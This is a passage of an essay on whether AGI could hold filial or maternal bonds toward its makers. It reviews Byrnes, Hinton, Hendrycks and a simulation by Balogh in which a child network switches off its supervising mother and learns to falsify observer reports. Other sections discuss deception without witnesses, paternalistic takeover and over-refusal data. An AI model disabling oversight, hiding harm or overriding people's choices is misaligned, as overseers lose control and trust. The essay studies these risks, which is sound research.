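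The AGI would then have to apply these concepts only to people. Humans seem to have innate detectors for faces, gaits, voices and soft touch. Programmers could install artificial ones and reward the AGI for attending to whatever triggered them. If the detectors missed people, the AGI might be as indifferent to us as we are to bacteria. If they responded too readily, it might spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

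Finally, the programmers would connect these thoughts to reward. Watching videos could be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward needs people who react to the AGI itself. Byrnes suggests ordinary conversation, in which someone asks the AGI to solve a problem and is pleased when it does. The programmers could also choose whose approval the AGI wanted by training software to recognise those people. Byrnes notes that parents lack this control when their teenagers come to admire bad people.

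Developers could use this to make an AGI look up to them, which is the nearest thing in Byrnes's scheme to a filial bond. But they could equally point the software at somebody else, whereas the other person in an affectional bond is irreplaceable. The AGI might still come to value particular people through years of shared work, as humans do, but the drives he describes don't guarantee it.

Byrnes is wary of making approval the main source of good behaviour. If an AGI learns from moments when a person approves of it, every such moment involves approval but only some involve honesty, so he expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He therefore prefers virtues that grow out of the AGI's existing likes and dislikes. For example, an innate dislike of confusion might develop into pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He would most like to see a disagreeable, truth-seeking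 AGI that keeps pressing people when it thinks they are wrong. It would somewhat resemble the son in the *Classic of Filial Piety* who argues with his father, but without the deference. Byrnes expects this plan to fail, and prefers it only because his other ideas seem worse.

### Is filial feeling in an AI unlikely?

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, think AI is quite unlikely to have filial feelings, because so many things had to come together for humans to have them. Early humans were mammals and so invested heavily in their young, and their large brains made childhood unusually long and demanding. They lived in groups, which gave them protection from predators, shared food and tools to copy. Old people passed on knowledge and, like older children, helped with childcare, so people who cared for their parents left more descendants. Cultures that encouraged such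 care also did better. Yudkowsky and Soares expect none of this to be true of AI. Even if all of it were, they add, other influences might matter, such as chance differences in how an AI reflects on itself.

This is a good argument against expecting filial feeling to appear by itself, but a weaker argument that developers could not produce it, because evolution's route need not be the only one. Humans bred dogs from wolves, and a dog raised in a family usually becomes attached to it, although dogs share none of the human history of grandmothers and long childhoods. Developers also choose which systems to keep, and could deliberately select for attachment. However, dogs' ancestors already had a mammal's capacity for social bonds, and no dog has ever outgrown its owner in power.

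A father's essay, *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, describes it as encouraging that evolution has made most parents put their children's interests before their own, though it admits that this solution is not fail-safe. However, evolution favours parents' care for their children far more readily than children's care for their parents.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second objection, which applies even if developers try hard. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, but humans came to want things that were once correlated with it, such as sex and sweet food, and care little about how many descendants they have. Similarly, an AI trained to love its parents might understand what people mean by filial responsibility but care about something else that was merely correlated with it in training. Byrnes's worry about Hugh is a specific case, in which the appearance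 of honesty replaces honesty.

### What models take from human text

One reply is that AI is connected to human history because it learns from what humans have written. Mossakowski and Grass compare pre-training to the structure nature gives a child, and Mazzu's plan depends on the same idea. If they are right, a model might learn a child's response to kindness from millions of descriptions of it, without anyone programming it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI will acquire human preferences this way. They expect its preferences to be related to ours, but in a strange and complicated way.

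Research since then has shown that training text does affect how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained fairly small language models on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI. When they added artificial documents about AI behaving badly, the models gave more harmful answers on a test of how an AI should act. When they added documents about AI behaving well, the rate of harmful answers fell from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects without removing them. This supports Mazzu's mechanism much better than his own queries do, because the researchers changed the text and measured the difference. But the documents were about good conduct in general, and choosing the better answer on a test is very different from being devoted to someone.

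In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples did not mention morality, yet the model then gave malicious answers to selected unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, and its output sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave humans. Researchers at OpenAI later identified a pattern of activity inside the model that drove this behaviour. In the pre-training text, quotations from morally dubious characters activated this pattern most strongly.

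A language model seems to learn many kinds of character from human writing, and further training can bring one of them forward, sometimes by accident. The writing includes Zengzi, who always told his father that there was food left, and also the sons of Xiajia, who argued over which of them should pay. Developers could try to train a model to be more like Zengzi, but the effect might be shallow. Mossakowski and Grass cite work from 2024 in which 340 training examples were enough to remove the protections a model had gained in post-training. A model trained to act like a devoted son may stop doing so under different training, and its devotion may not extend to people in situations that the stories never covered.

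These results count against both extremes. Models do pick up attitudes from human text, so the lack of a shared evolutionary history does not rule out a filial bond. But training on code with security flaws turned a model malicious, which is the sort of odd link between training and preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

The other reply is to copy human drives instead of human writing. If people inherit fairly general motives, and these extend to parents because of upbringing and a shared life, an AGI would not need the whole history of human families to develop something similar. Sympathy and a concern for approval might be enough, given the right experience. That makes Byrnes's route more plausible than Yudkowsky and Soares's list of conditions suggests. Yet nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and Byrnes thinks any such system would fall well outside the human range, since it would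 probably grow up without a human body or community. Its developers could not assume it would turn out as people do, and even some people, with the full set of drives and a human childhood, do not keep in touch with their parents as adults.

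## Whether the bond would last as an AGI's power grows

Suppose one of these methods works, and a young AGI cares about its developers and wants them to think well of it. At that stage they can still inspect it, retrain it and switch it off. A few years later it may do all their work better than they can and be able to deceive them with almost no risk of discovery. Much smaller changes can weaken a human motive. A man who takes his father's shopping round every Saturday might stop if the aunt and neighbours who would notice all moved away.

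### Good conduct without witnesses

Byrnes's plan relies on Approval Reward, the drive that makes it pleasant to be well thought of. He was long unsure whether this drive would restrain a being far more powerful than the people whose approval it wanted. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, each expressing part of his own view.

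The pessimist begins with the theory that people mostly pursue prestige, even when they sincerely believe otherwise. Byrnes thinks this theory explains less than its supporters claim but is sometimes right. A superintelligence with this motive could get far more admiration by brainwashing people than by earning it. It could then alter their brains so that they admired it more intensely than any human now can.

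The pessimist's other example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, but he imagines this only because it could happen, however unlikely. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could detect, and nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other, but it would not protect humans from something much stronger.

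The optimist replies that people also take pride in how they behave. Some try to act as Jesus would want, or even a cartoon character they admire. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so wanting to deserve its good opinion gives no reason to seek power over anyone. Byrnes's honesty seems to be an example of this pride, since he mainly fears falling short of his picture of himself as honest and correct. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he readily contradicts people in public when he is confident he is right, knowing that they will think less of him.

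An AGI that only feared discovery might behave as well for a time as one attached to people. But Byrnes points out that if such a system were ruthless, it would wait to act until it had a really good plan. While its developers still had some power over it, they could easily mistake its caution for kindness.

The pessimist then doubts that pride can last without occasional approval or shame from real people, because people often go wrong when they are isolated or when nobody can check their power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's opinion stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of great power in Singapore. The optimist adds that if humans do need occasional contact with people who could catch them out, engineers might find what causes that need and leave it out of an AGI.

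Human examples can support either side only up to a point, because nobody has ever had as much power over everyone else as a superintelligence might. The English carers who looked after relatives with dementia had great power over them, and very few reported violence, which favours the optimist a little. But these carers had siblings, doctors and the police around them, and Lee had rivals, voters and foreign governments to consider.

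Byrnes concludes that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they need a particular kind of setup to arise. He gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. Bob may take up wine because the people he admires value it, or he may love the taste, come to admire others who share his love, and so become proud of his own knowledge. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI, because Bob would still like wine if he changed his friends, whereas on the first route he might lose interest.

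A similar route could lead to kindness. People learn early to like being around those who are kind to them and to people they care about. Byrnes thinks this liking can turn into pride in being kind oneself. An AGI that valued kindness for this reason would be kind even when its developers weren't watching, although it would not necessarily favour them over anyone else.

How long such pride lasts may depend on what produces it. Byrnes once explained part of it by people's tendency to assume that others like what they like. An intelligent AGI would soon discover that this assumption is often false, and any pride based on it might then disappear. Byrnes now leans towards thinking that thoughts about one's own pleasures and thoughts about other people's feelings influence each other directly, without any false belief. Pride produced this way would be more likely to last as the AGI grew more intelligent,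 but he is still quite uncertain about this explanation.

An AGI's other desires could also weaken its good conduct. If it wants people to be happy and also wants to respect their norms, it could shift those norms little by little, without breaking any, until they allowed whatever produced the most pleasure. The pessimist notes that human culture has drifted a long way with hardly any forethought. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AGI could foresee the drift and decide against it. Byrnes thinks this failure is possible but not inevitable. In his view, avoiding it depends on the relative strength of the two drives, though nobody yet knows the right balance.

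### What would remain of an upbringing

Programmers can choose an AGI's early experiences, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning in a world they do not control. Byrnes compares this to children who move to a distant city and find that other habits and beliefs suit them better, whether their parents like it or not. He therefore suggests that, as a first approximation, developers should mostly ignore the childhood of an AGI that will spend a long time in the world, because it will settle into whatever suits its reward function and circumstances.

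He holds a similar view of people. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* he writes that genes predict much of people's personalities, which are mostly independent of how their parents raised them, except in cases such as serious abuse or neglect. This is weaker evidence about a filial bond than it may seem, because upbringing can determine whom a person loves even if it has little effect on their personality. A shy woman would probably be just as shy if another family had raised her, but she would love a different mother.

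Continued learning could change an AGI's motives as well as make old lessons fade. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, learning shapes a brain-like AGI's motives to fit its reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. For example, an AGI that is rewarded when its developers smile may at first want them to be pleased. With enough experience, it may come to want the smiles themselves and find that it can get them by force.

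Its developers could stop the rewards from changing its motives, but this has a drawback too. The AGI would keep learning about the world, and its earlier motives might no longer mean what they once did. Suppose it learned not to mislead its developers when they were five people who read its reports. Ten years later, those five may have retired and other AI systems may read the reports. The old motive would not determine whom it should now be honest with.

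In Byrnes's account of Approval Reward, how much someone wants another person's approval depends on how emotionally arousing they find thinking about that person. For years, a child finds its parents more exciting than anyone else. An AGI that understood its developers completely might find them rather dull and care less about their opinion. Programmers could install software to keep their approval rewarding, but it would work only as long as the AGI left it alone.

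An AGI's ability to alter itself could also make a bond permanent. Code is much easier to edit than a brain, and Byrnes expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly, perhaps before its early experiences have had time to fade. An AGI that cared about its developers would have a reason to preserve that concern, because it would expect to treat them worse without it. But it might also preserve its mistakes, such as an exaggerated trust in five particular engineers or a crude idea of what is good for them.

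Byrnes describes a dilemma over whether an AGI's values should stay open to change. If they do, nobody can predict what it will want after it has learned much more. If the AGI fixes its values, it gives up the chance of moral growth, and those values may fail in a world very different from the one in which they formed. He leans towards leaving them open, as human values are, and trusting the AGI to use foresight to protect what matters most to it. He also thinks that if his proposals worked at all, they would keep working after an AGI rewrote itself or built successors, though he says he has not thought about this very carefully.

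### A network that learns care from its mother

In November 2026 Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Hungary tested part of this problem in a simulated world small enough to check exhaustively. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, one neural network, the mother, raises another, the child, to look after third parties. Occasionally someone gets thirsty and asks for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. The water is sometimes poisoned, and the child must then replace it first. Bringing clean water to the right person earns the child a token of thanks, R, worth 3. The child can also spend a step on its own task, which earns it a reward r.

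If the child proposes something harmful, the mother ends its turn, so it earns no more reward, and her choice takes effect instead. The child learns from her judgements to score each action between 0 and 1 by its immediate and later effects on people. A separate veto then removes every action that scores below one half. If they all do, it keeps only those with the highest score. The child uses its own reward only to choose among the remaining actions.

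A penalty for harm would not be enough, because the child prefers to do harm as soon as r is greater than R plus the penalty. A penalty of 10 fails once r passes 13, and a penalty of 1,000 fails once r passes 1,003. The veto has no such limit. In five runs, Balogh removed the mother after the child had learned her judgements, added two new people and raised r from 2 to 60. Measured harm stayed at 0.0118 per step, the lowest level possible in that world.

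### When the child switches its mother off

Balogh also gave the child an action that disables the mother. Her supervision now costs it something, because at an urgent request it has to bring water instead of doing its own work. In a simplified world with two people and only clean water, the child keeps her if R is at least R*, where

R*/r = γ³p / (1 − γ + γp)

Here r is the child's reward for a step of its own work, and R* is the smallest token of thanks that makes keeping the mother worthwhile for the child. At a step when nobody is waiting, someone asks for water with probability p. The discount factor is γ, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much to the child as the same reward now.

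The child decides when someone is waiting and only one step remains. If it brings the water, it loses r − R compared with doing its own work, and it will lose the same again at every later request. If it switches the mother off, it loses r once, because this takes a step, and after that nobody interrupts it. The right-hand side of the formula is the weight the child gives now to the next urgent request. With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, this is 0.4287 / 0.525, or 0.8165, so all the requests together, including the present one, count as 1 / (1 − 0.8165), or about 5.45 requests.

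If r is 3.5, the child's loss from keeping the mother is 0.5 × 5.45, or about 2.7, and its loss from switching her off is 3.5, so it keeps her. If r is 4, the losses are 5.45 and 4, so it switches her off. The two losses are equal when r is 3 / 0.8165, or about 3.67. Above that, a token of 3 is no longer enough to make the child keep her.

The table gives this limit for other values of γ and p.

| γ | p | R*/r | Own reward above which a token of 3 is not enough |
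|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.427 | 7.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.746 | 4.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.817 | 3.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.843 | 3.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.961 | 3.12 |

A more patient child has a stronger reason to remove its mother, because it gives more weight to future interruptions. As γ approaches 1, the token has to be worth as much as the child's own work. In all five simulation runs with r at 6, children under this kind of supervision frequently switched the mother off. When she only corrected their mistakes and let them keep earning, they almost never did, but they also hadn't learned to care, because she was doing the work for them.

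In the rotten kid theorem, a selfish daughter stops helping once she earns enough to do without her father's gifts. Similarly, an AGI's own projects would probably become more valuable to it as its abilities grew, so any fixed reward for accepting supervision would eventually be too small.

The rule of care does not prevent this, because it covers harm to people who need water and the mother is not one of them. A child that never lets a stranger go thirsty can still get rid of the network that taught it to care. A designer could try extending the rule to protect her, but Balogh did not test this. The result is a warning about relying on general kindness to protect an AGI's makers. It does not show what a real bond would do, because the child has no attachment to its mother that might make it want to keep her.

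### What a more capable child might do

Balogh did not test whether the child's care would last if the child became more capable than its mother. Raising r from 2 to 60 gives the child a stronger incentive to neglect people but does not make it better at planning. The closest the study comes to giving the child more power is adding an action called "hide", which gives as much reward as the fastest version of the child's own work and falsifies what an observer sees.

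One child had learned its judgements from reports of what happened to people. Once it could hide, it did so at almost every step, often while someone was waiting for water. Harm rose to 0.264 per step, 22 times the unavoidable level, but the reports showed none. Another child judged actions by their actual effect on people. It recognised that hiding left someone thirsty and didn't hide when doing so would cause harm. Harm stayed at the unavoidable level, and none of it was hidden.

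This is close to what Byrnes's pessimist fears, and it suggests that an AGI's care should depend on what happens to its developers rather than on what they say about it. But Balogh gave the second child a correct vocabulary of harm and a way to observe people's real condition. A child that could fake a person's relief as well as the report of it would also defeat this design.

Later teaching could also weaken the child's judgement, which gives a missed request a score of 0.2. If a second teacher who always says that everything is fine supplies a fraction f of the lessons, the score moves towards (1 − f) × 0.2 + f, which reaches one half when f is 0.375. Above that fraction, the rule begins to permit neglect. In runs with f between 0.40 and 0.55, this took 11 to 27 updates, but the child began to make wrong choices noticeably often only 129 to 535 updates later, when it had discovered that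 it could now neglect requests. An AGI's conduct towards its developers might likewise look normal for some time after it had lost the constraint that kept it normal.

In another experiment, Balogh trained the networks in a way that made harmful and harmless speech harder to tell apart. Without a safeguard, two of the three networks came to forbid every available action in some situations, and the third permitted harmful speech. With a safeguard that accepted a change only if the network could still make all the required judgements, they made no such errors. But in one run the safeguard rejected 72 of 120 proposed changes. A company competing to build the most capable system would have a reason to turn such a safeguard off, and so might the system itself. Geoffrey Hinton thinks that a caring machine would not want to remove its own care. Balogh has no general result on whether the system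 would choose to keep the safeguard.

### Further training in language models

Further training can leave a language model's disposition partly intact, as in the experiments by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, or overturn it, as training on insecure code did with GPT-4o. The new training data need not mention the disposition. Balogh describes work by Cloud and colleagues, published in 2026, in which one model picked up another's behavioural traits by learning from its outputs, even when those outputs were only sequences of numbers or computer code. In their experiments, this happened when the two models shared a base model or already behaved alike. Someone who checked the data for hostile remarks about humans would therefore miss such a change.

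These experiments record how a model answers questions or which traits it displays, not whether it has a bond, and none of the models had a particular person it might have been attached to. Attachment to a person could be sturdier or more fragile than a general tendency to give harmless answers. But the results show that seemingly irrelevant training can change a model's conduct, so developers could not assume that a bond was safe just because nobody had tried to alter it.

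### Shared history and its share of the whole

A bond might last longer if an AGI had reason to regard its developers as part of itself. In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) proposes that a rational agent should care about others in proportion to how much of its own identity they carry. This proportion, which he calls connectedness, depends on what the agent shares with someone, such as memories and projects, and anything that many others also share counts for less. Hendrycks wants AI systems to build long private histories with particular people, so that an AI that lost those people would lose part of itself.

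In its simplest form, his formula adds up the information that the AI and another party share, dividing each piece by the number of parties who hold it, and then divides the total by all the information in the AI's identity. Suppose that identity contains 1,000 units, and the AI shares 10 of them with one developer and no one else. Two parties hold each shared unit, so the 10 units count as 5, and the connectedness is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the AI's identity then grows to 100,000 units while their shared history stays the same, connectedness falls to 0.005 per cent.

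Hendrycks hopes that shared history will keep accumulating. But a person can talk with an AGI for only a few hours a day, and an AGI that thinks much faster than people do would gather other experience far more quickly. By his formula, the AGI's concern for its developers would then shrink as it grew.

Human attachment does not seem to weaken as a person accumulates other memories. A woman of fifty has many more memories than she had at ten, and most of the new ones have nothing to do with her mother, but that may not lessen her grief when her mother dies. If developers could create an attachment to someone irreplaceable in an AGI, it might therefore outlast the kind of concern that Hendrycks describes.

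### Honouring makers for the sake of one's successors

Hendrycks argues that an AGI also has a selfish reason to be loyal to its makers. Today's most advanced AI will be obsolete tomorrow, so "every mind eventually becomes a vulnerable predecessor". If an AGI discards its makers because they have become weak, it endorses a rule under which its own successors may discard it. Other AI systems will also trust it less when they notice that it keeps its commitments only while the balance of power suits it. The argument resembles Cigno's family constitution, under which a woman who abandons her mother loses her claim on her own children.

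Hendrycks adds a way to enforce the rule. He imagines future communities that use shared resources to keep old minds running and to restore those that have stopped. An AI that had wantonly harmed others would get less of this help, or none. Later communities could carry out the threat because leaving a harmful mind switched off saves resources, and any of them could do so without the others' agreement. Hendrycks would still let offenders regain their standing, so that they always felt they had something to lose.

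He even suggests that an AI could already be in a simulation run by people or machines who are deciding whether to revive it. In effect, he answers Byrnes's pessimist by suggesting that the AGI may be watched by others more powerful than itself. He concedes that reputation alone is rarely an absolute deterrent.

One objection is that an AGI able to discard humanity might never be vulnerable to minds it did not control. It could improve itself instead of being replaced, or design a successor whose main aim was to look after it. Either would protect it far better than setting a good example by treating humans well. Hendrycks can reply that every mind, however capable, faces some chance of ruin, and that ruin becomes likely over a long enough time. An AGI that had escaped its makers' control would also have good evidence that makers can lose control of what they create.

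Whether an AGI stays loyal also depends on how many resources loyalty takes. Suppose that looking after humanity took a millionth of an AGI's resources, and that it would lose everything if it were discarded. Loyalty would then be worthwhile if it reduced the AGI's chance of being discarded by more than one in a million. A superintelligence might well stay loyal for that reason, even if it was fairly sure of its control over its successors.

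A stronger objection is that the AGI can choose a narrower rule. It could teach its successors to honour only predecessors above a certain level of intelligence, or only those who can still do useful work, which would include itself and leave humans out. Many of the societies Glascock studied treated their own elderly parents in much this way, supporting those who could still function and neglecting those who could not. The successors might have no reason to prefer a rule that also covered humans, since an old AGI would probably be much more like them, and more useful to them, than any human. Hendrycks's argument would then give the AGI a reason to be loyal to minds like its own, and its makers would benefit only if its successors refused to exclude humans.

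## Protective or paternalistic care from a more powerful AGI

An AGI that cared about people could still run their lives. The woman who tricked her mother into leaving Alabama did it because she cared, and she needed only an invitation to California to do it. If an AGI's concern for people lasted, its effect on them would depend on the kind of concern. The best-known proposal is to model it on a mother's concern for her child.

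### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that companies should give AI "maternal instincts". He expects any smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he thinks developers should stop trying to dominate such systems. He chose mothers because, he said, the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

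Hinton's example of a baby controlling its mother shows that a weak party can secure a strong one's attention and protection, but not that the strong one will obey its decisions. The baby affects when its mother acts more than what she does. She gets up when it cries at three in the morning, but she decides whether it is hungry or has a wet nappy, and she has it vaccinated however loudly it objects. Similarly, a cat's owner gets up to feed it but also has it neutered.

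A mother and her baby are not really the only case in which a more capable party does what a less capable one wants. The owner of a firm may direct engineers much cleverer than she is, and Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, gave away leftover food as his old father wished. But the owner has contracts and money, and Zengzi had grown up with a strict norm of filial duty. A baby has only its mother's readiness to respond, and people facing a superintelligence might be in the same position.

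Hinton continued to make the case in 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he told a Toronto audience that the idea was the best he could do so far, and that only caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones. On one of his slides, such an AI was described as wanting humans to be happy and to realise "their full but rather limited potential". In October he spoke at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) introduces his theme with a tiger cub that may devour its owners once grown, and with the alternative of an AI more like a mother than an obedient assistant. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he also asked whether an AI able to change its own code would keep such a disposition.

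Fabbretti (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*, also reports that Hinton wants AI to care about people even more than about itself, and that he says almost nobody is working on how to achieve this. Yet Hinton thinks it would be hypocritical to grant fewer rights to an AI that had become more intelligent than humans. These views are in some tension, because an AI with full rights could presumably put itself first sometimes, as human mothers do.

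### What other researchers object to

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to achieve set goals within fixed guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of LeCun's proposed guardrails, including subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Subservience and empathy can conflict. If an old man asks for his ladder a week after fainting, a subservient machine would hand it to him but an empathetic one might hide it, so the designer would have to decide which guardrail takes priority.

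The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie, which favours his view, adds that a machine that merely simulates caring may stop when its incentives change. That argument concerns whether the care would last more than what it would be like. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and old friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, an objection that would apply even if his plan worked perfectly.

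### Mothers and grown children

A mother responds to her child's helplessness. A newborn has no opinions about where to live, so at first she has no wishes of his to override, and by the time he has opinions, she is teaching him many of them. Her authority is easy to justify partly because it is temporary. She lets him cross the road alone at nine or ten because she has expected since he was two that she eventually would.

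A grown son normally has no authority over his father, who once decided things for him and has a house, friends, debts, habits and a settled view of how he wants to live. The son needs a reason to acquire any, such as evidence that his father can no longer follow what the doctor tells him. Even then, he can ask what his father would have wanted, because there are seventy years of wishes to consult.

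In this comparison, people facing an AGI are much more like the father. They are adults with settled aims, and the AGI's developers will once have had authority over it. People will not have declined, so an AGI that judged competence as English courts do would let nearly all of them make their own ordinary decisions. It would find them all permanently incompetent only if it compared them with itself.

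A mother's power is tolerable because her baby will grow up, but the baby in Hinton's model also may never do so. *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have* tries to address this by arguing that a superintelligence should be the parent of a flourishing humanity, aim for people's autonomy, and withdraw its support step by step as they become more competent. This would work for skills people can acquire, such as running a fair court system or doing their own mathematics. But if the child's potential is, in the words of Hinton's slide, rather limited, a parent who waits for the child to catch up before handing over the big decisions would wait forever.

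One advantage of modelling an AGI's care on a mother's rather than a grown child's is that a mother's motive is sturdier. Hamilton's rule favours care for the young under far wider conditions than care for the old, and many grown children do little for their parents. An AGI designed to copy filial feeling might likewise do little for people. A designer could try to combine a mother's persistence with a grown child's respect, but nobody has shown that these traits can be separated from the rest of each relationship. Mothers will also fight to protect their young, and Hinton counts on this when he expects caring AIs to deal with rogue ones. But this protectiveness can also harm the innocent, as when a mother bear attacks hikers who meant no harm to her cubs.

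### How kindness could turn into control

Hinton expects an AGI to take control even if it cares about people and has no interest in power for its own sake. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports his example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted the reduction so that they could live in a better world. Understanding people's purposes would therefore prevent the crudest disasters, but Hinton thinks even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". Parents do the same when they tie a four-year-old's shoelaces to catch a bus.

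The AGI could also want the wrong things for people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes gives the example of an AGI with Sympathy Reward but no Approval Reward, which straps everyone to tables on heroin drips. He argues that a workable balance between the two drives must exist, because an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override everything else and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should have an effect without taking over.

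The workable range of weights might shift as an AGI becomes more capable, though. Suppose an AGI multiplies any pleasure it can give someone by a weight w and subtracts 30 for overruling a refusal. An old man who doesn't want to move would gain 10 units of pleasure from living in a warmer, better-staffed place. The AGI moves him against his will only if 10w is more than 30, so with w at 1 it leaves him where he is. Later it learns how to alter his brain to give him 1,000 units. With w still at 1, it would do so even if he refused. Preventing this would require w to be below 0.03, but the AGI would then have little motivation to give him small pleasures, such as a cup of tea.

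A refusal would not have this weakness if it worked as a veto instead of being weighed against the benefits. Balogh's simulated child used a veto of this kind against harmful actions, and the veto held when the child's own reward rose thirtyfold. For an AGI that cared about people, though, the veto would have to cover beneficial actions too, and it would be only as good as the refusal that triggered it.

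Yudkowsky and Soares expect worse, and doubt that training would produce the intended kind of care at all. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, they suggest that an AI with its own version of filial responsibility could freeze people as if in amber or keep them alive against their will. It could also stop them having children, make the last generation modestly comfortable and take the rest of the universe for itself. Each outcome preserves something a loving child wants, such as a living parent or a comfortable old age, without regard for what the parent thinks.

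They offer these as illustrations and say that the real outcome would probably be stranger. The second has a familiar human version. Some families insist on every possible treatment for a dying father who has said he wants none, and few people would say that they do not love him. But doctors, the law and the limits of medicine end such treatment fairly soon, and a superintelligence could remove all three constraints. The argument also applies to parental feeling. An AI trained to be maternal could as easily come to like human helplessness, since helplessness triggers a mother's care.

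### Care that stops at what the weaker party can imagine

An obvious remedy is to make the AGI do only what people themselves would recognise as help. Computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* examines this idea by imagining that ants had somehow made humans serve them. The humans must do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it, regardless of what humans think is good for ants. Conitzer writes seven short memoirs by such humans, each under a different arrangement.

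| What the humans may do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill anteaters, without studying the world | A disease destroys colonies and the humans have no idea why |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to spear them |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, and the colonies collapse |
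| Only pass on information | They can report food and predators, but cannot explain infection |
| Act on their own theories, in ways ants can recognise | They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They settle the galaxy to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| Whatever a council thinks the ants would want if they understood | They send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light, and the council disagrees about it |

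In the fifth arrangement, the humans know how to save the colonies, but a rule meant to keep the ants in charge forbids it. This is the opposite of the heroin drip, because the humans respect the ants' point of view so strictly that the ants die. The sixth resembles the amber of Yudkowsky and Soares, although here the ants' own values keep them in place. The seventh no longer relies on asking the ants. Conitzer notes that if the council simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, that would reflect the council's idea of what is good for ants more than the ants' own.

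Unlike ants, people can tell a more powerful being what they want. A woman with pneumonia can take an antibiotic without knowing how it works, because she knows she wants to get better and can tell her doctor. Humanity could likewise ask an AGI to cure a disease by any safe means, and the AGI need not withhold an antifungal merely because nobody understands it. Such general permission works less well when the result, as well as the method, is beyond what people can picture. Nobody could tell an AGI whether humanity would want something as far beyond people as near-light-speed travel is beyond ants.

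How far the analogy applies depends on the size of the gap between people and AI. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will surpass people only to a degree that they could still follow with much effort and help. They could then contribute usefully to decisions, much as the bus driver could once have discussed his own operation with his daughter the surgeon. Conitzer finds it hard to be confident of this, since physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. He leaves out the possibility that people might enhance their own minds, which might let them outgrow the role of the child in Hinton's model.

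### Overprotection and deference in today's systems

Companies already have to decide how far their AI should protect users from themselves. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company tightened its restrictions, and in September it began passing emotionally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. Many paying adults resented the switch. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and promised to treat adults like adults. OpenAI has also built software to estimate a user's age. When in doubt, it gives the person the version for under-18s until they prove they are an adult, whereas English courts presume that adults can make their own decisions unless it is proved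 otherwise.

Some of this overprotection arises because few users are in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A hypothetical detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,350 people in danger and 9,985 who were not, so about seven in eight interventions would be unnecessary. These errors would hardly matter if the system only showed people a helpline number, but they would matter a great deal if a more powerful system locked their doors.

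Refusals are a cruder measure. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) tested 32 language models on 80,000 generated prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. Models that refused toxic prompts more often generally refused the harmless ones more often too. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the result is better evidence of a trade-off than of how today's systems behave. Refusals also usually protect third parties or the company's reputation at least as much as the user, so many of them are not paternalistic in Dworkin's sense.

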